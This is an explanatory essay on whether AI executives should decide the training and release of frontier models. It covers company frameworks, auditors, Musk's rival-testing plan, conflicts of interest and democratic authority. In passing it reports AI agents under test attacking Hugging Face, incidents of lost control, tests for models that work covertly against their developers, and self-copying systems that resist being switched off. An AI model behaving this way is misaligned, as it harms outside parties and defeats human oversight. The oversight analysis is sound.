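# Should AI company executives oversee the AI systems their companies build?

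## What a decisive oversight role is and who holds one today

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. These models can write software and operate computers with little supervision, and the same abilities can help an attacker break into a network or make a biological weapon. They can also act in ways their developers did not intend. Before a company trains such a model, uses it internally or sells access to it, somebody has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the practical question is who has the authority to refuse.

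At OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, executives largely hold the power to say no. "Executive" here means anyone who runs, founded or has a controlling stake in an AI company. Both companies held back models in autumn 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar policy of pausing internal training, or holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company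 needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Some people want executives to hold this power openly, because they understand the technology and have much to lose. Others think executives' financial interests and lack of a public mandate disqualify them.

### Advising, auditing and deciding

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker is free to reject. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews internal reports on a model, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Outside experts, industry bodies and government agencies can also advise.

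An auditor checks the company's work and reports on it. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work as embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety assessors with employee-like access to a company's systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look at whether models could work covertly against their developers, and METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these tasks includes approving or refusing a release.

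Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, and OpenAI disagree about how closely the assessors' access resembles an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But even an auditor who could read everything could only embarrass a company or give its decision-makers a reason to stop.

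A decisive oversight role gives its holder the power to decide whether an AI system may be trained, released or stopped. One test is whether the company can release a model over a person's objection. If it can, that person is advising or auditing. A person or group can also hold some of this power. For example, a committee may be able to delay a release but not order one.

The power also matters before release. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the more severe "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Someone who could veto only public releases would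 have had no say over the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing them.

### Inside a company, across an industry, in government

The same executive could hold a decisive role in three different places. The narrowest is the executive's own company, where the decision covers only that company's models. This is the usual arrangement today. Apart from any question about motives, its weakness is that a competitor can keep developing AI when the executive's company stops. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

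That rewrite also left more to judgement. The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It does commit to delay when it has a significant lead over competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases, more depends on the people who weigh the risks, so it matters more who they are.

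An industry body would let executives oversee competitors' AI systems as well as their own. Its members could set common standards or, in a stronger version, stop one another's models. A self-regulatory organisation is one such body. The industry funds it, and it sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. An executive who sits on one judges products that compete with their own, which tempts them to be harsh with rivals as well as lenient with their own company. Competition law is another obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Amodei has argued companies need a waiver from it, because the authorities could otherwise treat a collective slowdown as collusion. Aiden Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked in response whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should set safety standards for the entire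 world.

In government, an executive would hold public office, or a seat on a public body, with legal power over companies that never agreed to the arrangement. The AI companies have asked for more public authority in some form. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training, internal deployment and commercial release where they find the risk unacceptable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) attributes the size of AI's risks to the choices of the people who build it and "the societies that govern it". In September, OpenAI took a similar position on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people. It wrote that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices" (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). Anthropic also wrote in its February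 2026 policy that it is "likely" best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

These statements support giving power to a body outside the company, but they don't specify who would staff it. A regulator run by a serving AI executive would differ a good deal from one run by a civil servant. A reader can consistently accept that a chief executive has the final say over the company's own product and still oppose letting that person regulate other companies' products.

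### Conflict of interest, capture and skin in the game

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, gave a widely used account of conflicts of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article about medicine. In his account, a professional's primary interest is whatever their judgement should serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else they stand to gain, often money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

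The primary interest of somebody who oversees dangerous AI systems is the safety of the people those systems could harm. Secondary interests include the value of the overseer's shares, the company's revenue and its lead over rivals. Thompson saw nothing wrong with having secondary interests, since doctors need to earn a living and companies need income. They become a problem when they have too much influence on a decision that should depend on the primary interest. An executive who also oversees public safety is in an awkward position, because commercial success is part of the job of running a company but a secondary interest for an overseer.

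On this account, a person has a conflict of interest because of their position. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before the court has one as soon as the case arrives, before making any ruling. The usual remedy is recusal, which means stepping aside, and it is not an admission of wrongdoing. Other people cannot see how much a motive affected a decision, and the decision-maker may not know either, so rules are based on circumstances that anyone can check. Saying that an AI executive has a conflict of interest therefore does not accuse the executive of bad faith. The executive may still decide well, and having no stake does not guarantee a good decision.

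OpenAI and Anthropic already have different rules based on this idea. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The rule restricts the reasons directors may act on but does not change anyone's holdings.

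Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised since February 2026, an outside organisation that reviews the company's risk reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither may the individual reviewers or their superiors, who also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. These reviewers only comment. Executives make the decisions, and Anthropic's rules on risk reports and governance don't place these conditions on them.

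Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve those it should oversee. This can happen without bribery when an agency relies on an industry for information, staff and the jobs its officials take later.

A decision-maker has skin in the game if they personally lose when a decision goes wrong. Owning shares in the company can give them both skin in the game and a conflict of interest, because they lose money if a disaster ruins the company and may also lose money if caution delays a product.

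### Who decides on a release

OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work in broadly similar ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report and collect comments |
| Who decides | "OpenAI Leadership" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can hold up or overturn the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions and can delay a release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some risk reports; they receive the rest after the executives' approval |
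| What the rules leave open | The 2026 Frontier Governance Framework identifies no final decision-maker on release | The rules on risk reports and governance contain no procedure for reversing an ordinary approval |

In a statement for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". That power is broad as written, but the statement predates the company's current frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The document does not specify who approves it, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how OpenAI governs deployment. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the most severe risks, including single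 incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's arrangements were also changing during 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. That month OpenAI also dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). By November OpenAI was saying that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether every decision to advance a model reaches either body.

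Anthropic's policy is more specific about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. The policy's rules on these decisions do not cover disagreements between the chief executive and the officer.

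The board and the Trust must give explicit approval when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. A second check is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. But the check covers only one type of reasoning, and deciding whether the argument played "a major role" takes judgement.

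Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and the company needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. Anthropic sends reviewers a report within a week of giving it to the board, and they have 30 days to comment, so their comments will usually arrive after the executives have approved the report. The company says it wants to move towards completing outside review before the board and the Trust do their own reviews.

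So at both companies executives ordinarily make the decision, and directors have some means of intervening. A board's ability to use its power depends partly on who can appoint and dismiss its members, and therefore on who holds voting control.

These details do not apply to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI (now part of SpaceX), which set their own procedures. But in September 2026, leaders of Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord, which calls for an independent board committee to oversee safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions no power for that committee to block a release.

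Public debate over who should hold these powers began after the Hugging Face attack in July. It grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development that month, and President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

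## The case for putting executives in charge

People who want AI executives to have a larger role in oversight argue that executives understand the technology, hear about problems first, can act quickly, already control the projects and would suffer in a disaster themselves. Some of these arguments support only asking executives for advice, while others, if they hold up, support letting them decide. Elon Musk relied on several of these arguments in July 2026, when he proposed that AI companies check one another's models.

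### Musk's plan for rivals to test each other's models

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, Musk described a system that would work roughly like this:

1. The leading AI companies hold a call every week or two to discuss safety and security problems.
2. Before a company releases a model far more capable than any existing one, its competitors get a week or two to test it. They send it requests over an API, a connection between computer systems, so the developer never hands over the model itself.
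3. The competitors point out any dangers and recommend fixes.
4. If they think the model is very dangerous, they tell the government. If the developer does nothing about the danger, the government limits the release.

Musk would include Chinese companies, so the government that steps in could be the American or the Chinese one.

Musk expects peer review by rival labs to work because a rival has both the skill to spot a problem and a commercial reason to report it. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026). His model is the Motion Picture Association, the American film industry's trade association, which rates films for their suitability for children. The comparison is loose, because a rating mainly informs parents and a studio can release a film without one.

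The commercial motive could also distort the reviews. A company that tests a competitor's model will soon have its own tested by that competitor, so it may be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. It may also exaggerate a problem to delay a rival's product. The plan works only if companies would rather expose a rival's faults than trade favours, and somebody can tell real dangers from exaggerated ones. Competitors would also see a model only shortly before release, too late to prevent an incident during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

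Under this plan, no competitor could block a release. The developer's executives would keep the decision unless the government took it from them, and officials would rely on AI companies to tell them when to look. Musk's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Earlier in 2026, the US government held back its wide release by threatening export controls. Musk told The Economist that the government should have that power, but that Amazon, not an official, noticed the danger and called the White House. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary competitor would behave.

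In 2017 Musk wanted the government involved much earlier. On a Tesla earnings call that August, he said that the government should at least have "insight" into anything that puts the public at risk, "and then decide what rules are appropriate". He distinguished insight from oversight, as Korosec reported in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Officials would have studied the technology before writing rules, whereas in the 2026 plan the companies do the studying and officials wait for a call. Both plans let the government intervene. But in 2026 Musk complained that officials don't understand AI well enough to judge it, and the insight he asked for in 2017 is one way to fix that.

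### Technical knowledge

Musk objects to government reviewers on the grounds that a person who lacks "a deep technical understanding" and "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would find it hard to tell whether a company should release a model. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a similar argument about legislators on CNN on 13 September 2026. He said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI to know its "ins and outs", and that any regulation should be "a partnership with the industry itself", Common Dreams reported. According to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, Johnson did not object to companies choosing to slow down, but he opposed an "emergency moratorium" imposed by Congress. Later that month he said he hoped AI guardrails would be voluntary, as Stan reported in *'I hope it's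 voluntary'* (2026). Voluntary guardrails would give companies more power than an adviser has, because companies could decline to follow them.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, replied that by Johnson's reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aeroplanes. He wrote that members don't need a computer science degree to see why AI companies should be able to turn off systems that "go rogue".

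Lieu is right that legislators can set a requirement without knowing how to build the product, but checking whether a model meets it is harder. Anyone can see the point of an off switch, but it takes a specialist to establish that the switch will work on a system that can copy itself to other computers. In medicine and aviation, Congress leaves such checks to agencies whose staff can read a clinical trial or inspect an engine. Johnson's argument succeeds only if a comparable agency for AI would be unworkable, perhaps because it could not match the companies' salaries or because the technology changes too quickly for outsiders to keep up.

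Even if executives know their systems well, that is mainly a reason to ask for their opinion. Courts hear expert witnesses without letting them decide the verdict. AI companies treat their own specialists in much the same way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, advises the executives who make the decisions. Executives at these companies probably know less about some of the tests than the staff who ran them. Expertise would justify letting executives decide only if they had judgement that they could not explain to an outsider and that a public body could not get by hiring.

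### Musk as a presidential adviser

In late 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, launched a petition asking President-elect Donald Trump to make Elon Musk his special adviser on AI. ARI wanted to bring an executive's knowledge into government and hoped for 10,000 signatures within a month. The new post would have let Musk shape federal strategy, according to MacKenzie in *New Campaign Calls for Musk’s Appointment as Advisor on AI*. Satya Thallam, who ran ARI's government affairs work, said that Musk had "both pioneered AI advancement and consistently sounded the alarm" about its risks.

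Musk already owned xAI, so he would have been advising the president on rules for his own company and its competitors. ARI wrote in the petition that he would be an invaluable asset "with proper mechanisms in place to handle conflicts of interest", as quoted in The Hill's *Petition urges Trump to make Musk special adviser on AI*. That wording does not specify the mechanisms. Recusal would have been awkward, because almost any federal decision about frontier models affects xAI or a rival. Selling his stake would have resolved the financial conflict but also separated him from the work that was supposed to qualify him.

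In January 2025, as Trump returned to office, the newsletter Transformer similarly proposed that Musk take over the AI part of David Sacks's job as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and act as a bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington. It accepted that running xAI would "doubtless present conflicts of interest" but added that "in this administration, such difficulties seem easy enough to overcome". Even if the White House tolerated those conflicts, they could still bias Musk's decisions.

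Transformer also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 62% of voters wanted the administration to focus on Musk's AI proposals, while 11% preferred those of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has campaigned against AI regulation. Among Republicans, 76% preferred Musk's views. Both men have money in AI, so the poll does not show whether voters would choose an executive over an independent expert.

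The newsletter mainly criticized Musk for neglecting AI policy. He had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction, had supported a Californian bill to regulate it and now had influence with the president, yet he did not appear to have posted about AI policy since the election. If that is right, an executive who understands AI, fears its consequences and has political influence can still give his attention to other things.

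Both posts would have been advisory, since the president could have ignored Musk. Trump later gave other technology executives advisory roles. In March 2026 he named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to his council of science and technology advisers, but left out Musk and Sam Altman, as Goldman reported in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (2026).

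### Early access and speed

When a test reveals a dangerous ability, people inside the company can know about it long before anyone else. Musk told The Economist that he thought Anthropic had Mythos ready in February 2026, and that by July it "certainly" had something much better that it could release at any time. A regulator who saw only released models would always be examining models older than the company's latest.

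But Musk was making an inference about a competitor. An executive has early access only to their own company's systems, which is a reason to give them authority over those systems but not over other companies'. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but they don't share unreleased models, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that xAI is not a member. Musk's testing scheme would give rivals some of the access they now lack.

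Companies can also give outsiders early access. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI showed the US government its plans for the model and what the model could do. The company described this as a short-term step and did not expect it to become standard. If companies can brief officials or embedded evaluators in time, executives' early knowledge gives them a duty to report what they find. That knowledge would support giving executives a decisive role only if the facts reached everyone else too late, or in too raw a form, to be used.

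The argument from speed goes further, because it supports giving executives decisive power if no outside body can act fast enough. Asked when his system should start, Musk said "immediately" and called six months "a long time" in a field with several breakthrough announcements on some days. A legislature can take years to pass a law. If a model starts attacking other companies' computers, somebody has to be able to stop it that day, and warning a slow decision-maker is of little use.

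The argument from speed mainly supports giving executives the power to stop a project. A company could let its chief executive halt a project at once but still require someone else to agree before a release. The Mythos intervention suggests that government can sometimes act quickly too, and a law could authorise an official to issue emergency orders.

Delay also has drawbacks. Johnson argued that a moratorium would allow China to overtake the United States, and someone who accepts that will want quick approvals as well as quick stops. But the argument then depends on how much extra risk is justified to keep a national lead. Executives have no special expertise in that question, and the answer affects many people who have never used their products.

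### The power to stop a project

Executives control the computers and direct the staff, whatever the law says. Zuckerberg wrote on X in September 2026 that every AI company has "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely, according to Zee News. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking competitors to do the same. Vice President JD Vance also assumed that developers have this power when he criticised those who call for international rules, saying, "If you are building Frankenstein, stop."

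The delays at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that executives can hold back their own models, but not that they can stop the wider development of AI. In the July interview Musk described progress in AI and robotics as inexorable and said that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". He said he had helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and had unintentionally sped AI up. Anthropic's argument from February, that if one developer pauses alone, less careful developers set the pace, points to the same limit. Executives' practical power is therefore a poor reason to put them in charge of an industry.

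The argument from practical control is stronger inside a company, but it is still incomplete. Executives can stop a project, but that does not establish that they should be the ones to choose. An airline's managers can ground its aircraft, and a regulator can order them to do so. A government could treat AI companies in the same way. Practical control would justify leaving the choice to executives if outsiders could not reliably check that a company had obeyed, for example because it could continue a training run in secret. If outsiders can check, any system of oversight still needs the executives' cooperation, but it does not need to give them the final decision.

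### Something to lose

A personal stake, unlike knowledge, is a direct reason to let someone decide. The argument is that people choose more carefully when they will bear the loss themselves, which only helps if they make the choice rather than advise on it.

Huang expects the market to supply this pressure. He is president and chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI companies the chips they use to train their models. He left the post in November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). In September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he called safety "job one" and described it as an engineering problem. He said a company should not release a product it isn't confident in, and should pause if it feels that things are out of control. He thinks market forces already push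 companies to do this, so "we don't need any new laws".

Zuckerberg argued that users will avoid AI agents that don't follow their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind. He also said companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

Customers can punish a company for a product that fails them, but they have less reason to when it harms someone else. Hugging Face, for example, had not bought the agents that attacked it. Liability can cover outsiders, but a court can collect only what the company can pay, and only after the damage. Legislators and judges also have to define what a company owes, so Zuckerberg's version of the argument relies on law more than Huang's does. Either version justifies leaving decisions to executives only if the expected loss from carelessness outweighs the gain from releasing first, and if executives believe that it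 does while they are racing competitors.

Some executives also say that AI could kill everyone, themselves included, which is a worse prospect than any fine. However, a civil servant would die in the same disaster, so the fear of extinction does not make executives better overseers. But executives could lose their companies too, which gives them a particular reason to avoid smaller disasters that would ruin the business.

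### Altman's appeal for trust

At the same Salesforce event, Altman based his case on the industry's motives. He objected to companies that say they will behave responsibly only if others do, and said there should be "no qualifier". In his view, the public can rely on AI companies to "do the right thing", both because it is right and because people in the industry "feel the magnitude of this".

If the public could be sure that executives meant well, that would be a reason to leave the decision with them. But outsiders would have to be able to tell sincere executives from those who only sound sincere, and the executives' judgement would have to be as good as their intentions. Vance said that everyone he knew considered Amodei's fears genuine. This is some evidence about Amodei's motives, but not about those of anyone who later takes over his job.

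Altman attached conditions to the trust he asked for. Financial Express reported that he wanted a culture of "transparent reporting" when AI accidents happen, which would give the public information to check, and that he said the industry could not "impose" its "worldview on the future". He also told Fortune that those responsible for AI "cannot let egos or incentives for profit" get in the way, the same danger that critics see in the executive control he was defending.

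## The case for keeping executives out

Opponents of giving executives a decisive role see little reason to rely on the industry's good intentions. In September 2026, Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said "we can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself", according to Common Dreams. Greer accepted that the executives' warnings about AI deserved attention, but wanted lawmakers to take advice from independent experts, civil society and the communities AI affects most.

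Critics often treat three objections as one. Executives have money at stake, which may sway their judgement. If they write the industry's rules, they can use them to shut out competitors. And nobody gave them authority over the people who would suffer from a bad decision. An executive could address the first objection by selling their shares, and a neutral body could address the second by writing the rules, but even a wise executive with nothing to gain would still lack authority over those people.

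### Money

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI but still objects to giving him so much power. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concluded that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

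OpenAI was also heading for a share sale, but said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, yet Altman's company was more cautious by this measure. A single decision about a share sale is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, is suspicious of AI executives' warnings. He argues that when Altman predicts AI will eliminate huge amounts of human work, investors hear that they shouldn't miss out. In May 2025, David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic's concerns legitimate but said the company exaggerated them to get headlines. He is quoted in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom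 Bunker.

If these critics treat an executive's warnings as marketing and silence as negligence, it is hard to see what the executive could say to satisfy them. Conduct that costs a company money, such as Anthropic's November pause, is better evidence than anything its chief executive writes.

Commercial incentives don't always favour haste, either. In a post on 13 September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued, much like Zuckerberg, that liability for a damaging cyberattack and customers' demand for predictable systems gave OpenAI and Anthropic good commercial reasons to slow down. If he is right, the public would still need some other protection whenever caution was unprofitable.

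The same problem can affect the people who check an executive's work. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that an embedded evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the money to match Anthropic's pay would have to come from people already invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Amodei has pointed out that banks also have outside supervisors working alongside their staff, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

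A government inspector would probably earn less than an embedded evaluator, so might be just as tempted by a job at an AI company. But a law can make inspectors wait before taking one, and can let them demand documents a company would prefer to keep private. Karpf's argument therefore supports public powers and employment rules more than public employment itself.

### Rules that protect incumbents

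Established companies can benefit from regulation that also costs them money. Suppose a safety rule costs every company $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but one with $50 million would lose a fifth of its revenue. Kinzinger makes this argument about Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Large companies already have lawyers and compliance staff and start-ups don't, so the rule could become "a moat, dug by the incumbents". A rule can protect the public as well as the companies that proposed it, and Kinzinger also thinks the evaluators might be a good idea.

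A slowdown could have a similar effect. If every company has to develop AI more slowly, the company in the lead finds it easier to stay there.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the September proposals the work of a would-be "cartel". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the dominant companies setting both the rules and the pace. His main example is credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It gave official status to three rating firms and never published criteria for others to qualify. The three firms charged the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

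Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognised several more firms in the intervening years, which then merged with one another or with the original three. The example is still useful because it combines a barrier to entry with assessors who depend on the companies they assess. But a government agency created that barrier, and a public regulator that licensed AI companies without clear criteria could repeat the mistake even if no executive sat on it.

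Gomez also cites the exemption from competition law that European carmakers won in 1985. They argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who could sell and service them. He sees the same reasoning in Amodei's request for a waiver.

Gomez would lose out under rules that burden Cohere more than its larger rivals, so readers should take his interests into account, just as he asks them to take Amodei's into account.

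Sacks, who is more hostile to regulation, reaches a similar conclusion. In August he attacked a proposal that he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called it "FINRA for AI", after the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He said the "self" in self-regulatory was a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He expected models to queue for approval, like drivers at an American licensing office, while China moved ahead.

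In his September post, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that because they held a "duopoly" at the frontier, they didn't need the government's permission or a suspension of competition law, and had no reason to demand that evaluators police weaker competitors. But he also told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Such an agreement would carry the risk of collusion charges, which Amodei had raised. Each company can slow down alone without a waiver, and Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need one before it addresses safety.

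Whether a rule mainly protects incumbents depends on how legislators write it. They can exempt small companies, publish the criteria for a licence and pay for the tests with public money. An executive who helps draft the rule can favour a version that suits their company, and outsiders may not notice the alternatives.

### Why critics who disagree about regulation agree about executives

Sacks and Greer both oppose letting executives write the industry's rules, although Sacks wants less regulation than Amodei does and Greer wants Congress to act. Kinzinger thinks this opposition could unite progressives who distrust corporate power and conservatives who distrust monopolies. In his view, they only need to agree that a company's size and achievements are no evidence that it cares about the public's interests.

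Opponents of self-regulation would replace it with different things. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes several technology giants, blames "elite impunity", meaning that powerful people faced no consequences for disasters such as the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis. He wants the public to make the rules and enforce them with civil and criminal liability. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez thinks the solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry. Gomez also praised Trump's opposition to self-regulation, although Trump opposes most government regulation of AI too.

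Sacks, whose own financial interests drew scrutiny while he was in office, would leave safety mainly to the companies. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He said Amodei should explain how Anthropic can make advanced AI safe or let someone else lead the company. Sacks therefore accepts that executives should decide about their own models, but he objects to giving them power over competitors and to a regulatory process that might replace their liability for harm.

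This coalition could block an industry-run scheme without agreeing on an alternative. Executives would then keep making the decisions they make now, an outcome Sacks wants and Greer and Khanna are trying to prevent.

### Authority over the people who bear the risk

Some critics would object to an executive deciding how much danger everyone else should face, even if that executive had sold every share, treated competitors fairly and understood AI better than anyone alive. ITWeb published a version of this view, in which the industry's technical expertise is relevant but does not entitle it to set policy. The political theorists Robert Dahl and David Estlund worked out the reasons in general terms.

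Dahl used "guardianship" to mean rule by a minority whose knowledge and virtue supposedly qualify them to govern. Plato proposed it in the *Republic*, and Dahl thought it the most serious rival to democracy. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he distinguished it from ordinary reliance on experts. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can ask for another opinion or refuse the treatment. Citizens can likewise delegate decisions to experts and later take them back, but under guardianship they give up the final say.

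Dahl argued that technical knowledge is too narrow a qualification for governing. A ruler has to choose between goals, such as safety and prosperity, and decide how much of one to give up for another. Dahl doubted that anyone has a science that can settle such choices the way engineering can settle how strong a bridge is. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he applied the argument to weapons. A physicist can calculate what a warhead would destroy, but that calculation can't establish whether a country should threaten to destroy a city to prevent a war. Dahl also doubted that expert rulers would stay virtuous, or that people without power could rely on others to protect their interests.

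AI companies face choices that require moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, Hindustan Times reported. Even if he is exactly right, people would still have to decide whether a risk that large is worth taking for new medicines, or for a lead over China. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that a risk of catastrophe of even 0.1% would not be "remotely acceptable", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. That is a moral judgement, and Altman's training gives him no special claim to make it for other people. He seemed to recognise this when he added that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

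A defender of executives could reply that some people do have better moral judgement than others, and that a thoughtful executive may be one of them. Estlund's argument allows for this. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Some political decisions really are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
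3. Their knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, that knowing better entitles someone to command. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know what a neighbour should eat and still have no right to plan the neighbour's meals.

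In his view, someone is entitled to be boss only if the justification is one that every reasonable point of view could accept. Claims to superior wisdom usually fail this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Among AI executives, Huang thinks the industry needs no new laws, while Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training. To put the wisest executive in charge, the public would first have to decide which of them is right, which is the question the executive was supposed to answer.

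Estlund thinks authority can exist without actual consent. After a plane crash, he argues, a passenger should obey a flight attendant who is organising help for the injured, even without having agreed to take orders. By analogy, an executive could be justified in giving orders during an emergency, but not in deciding on a planned release.

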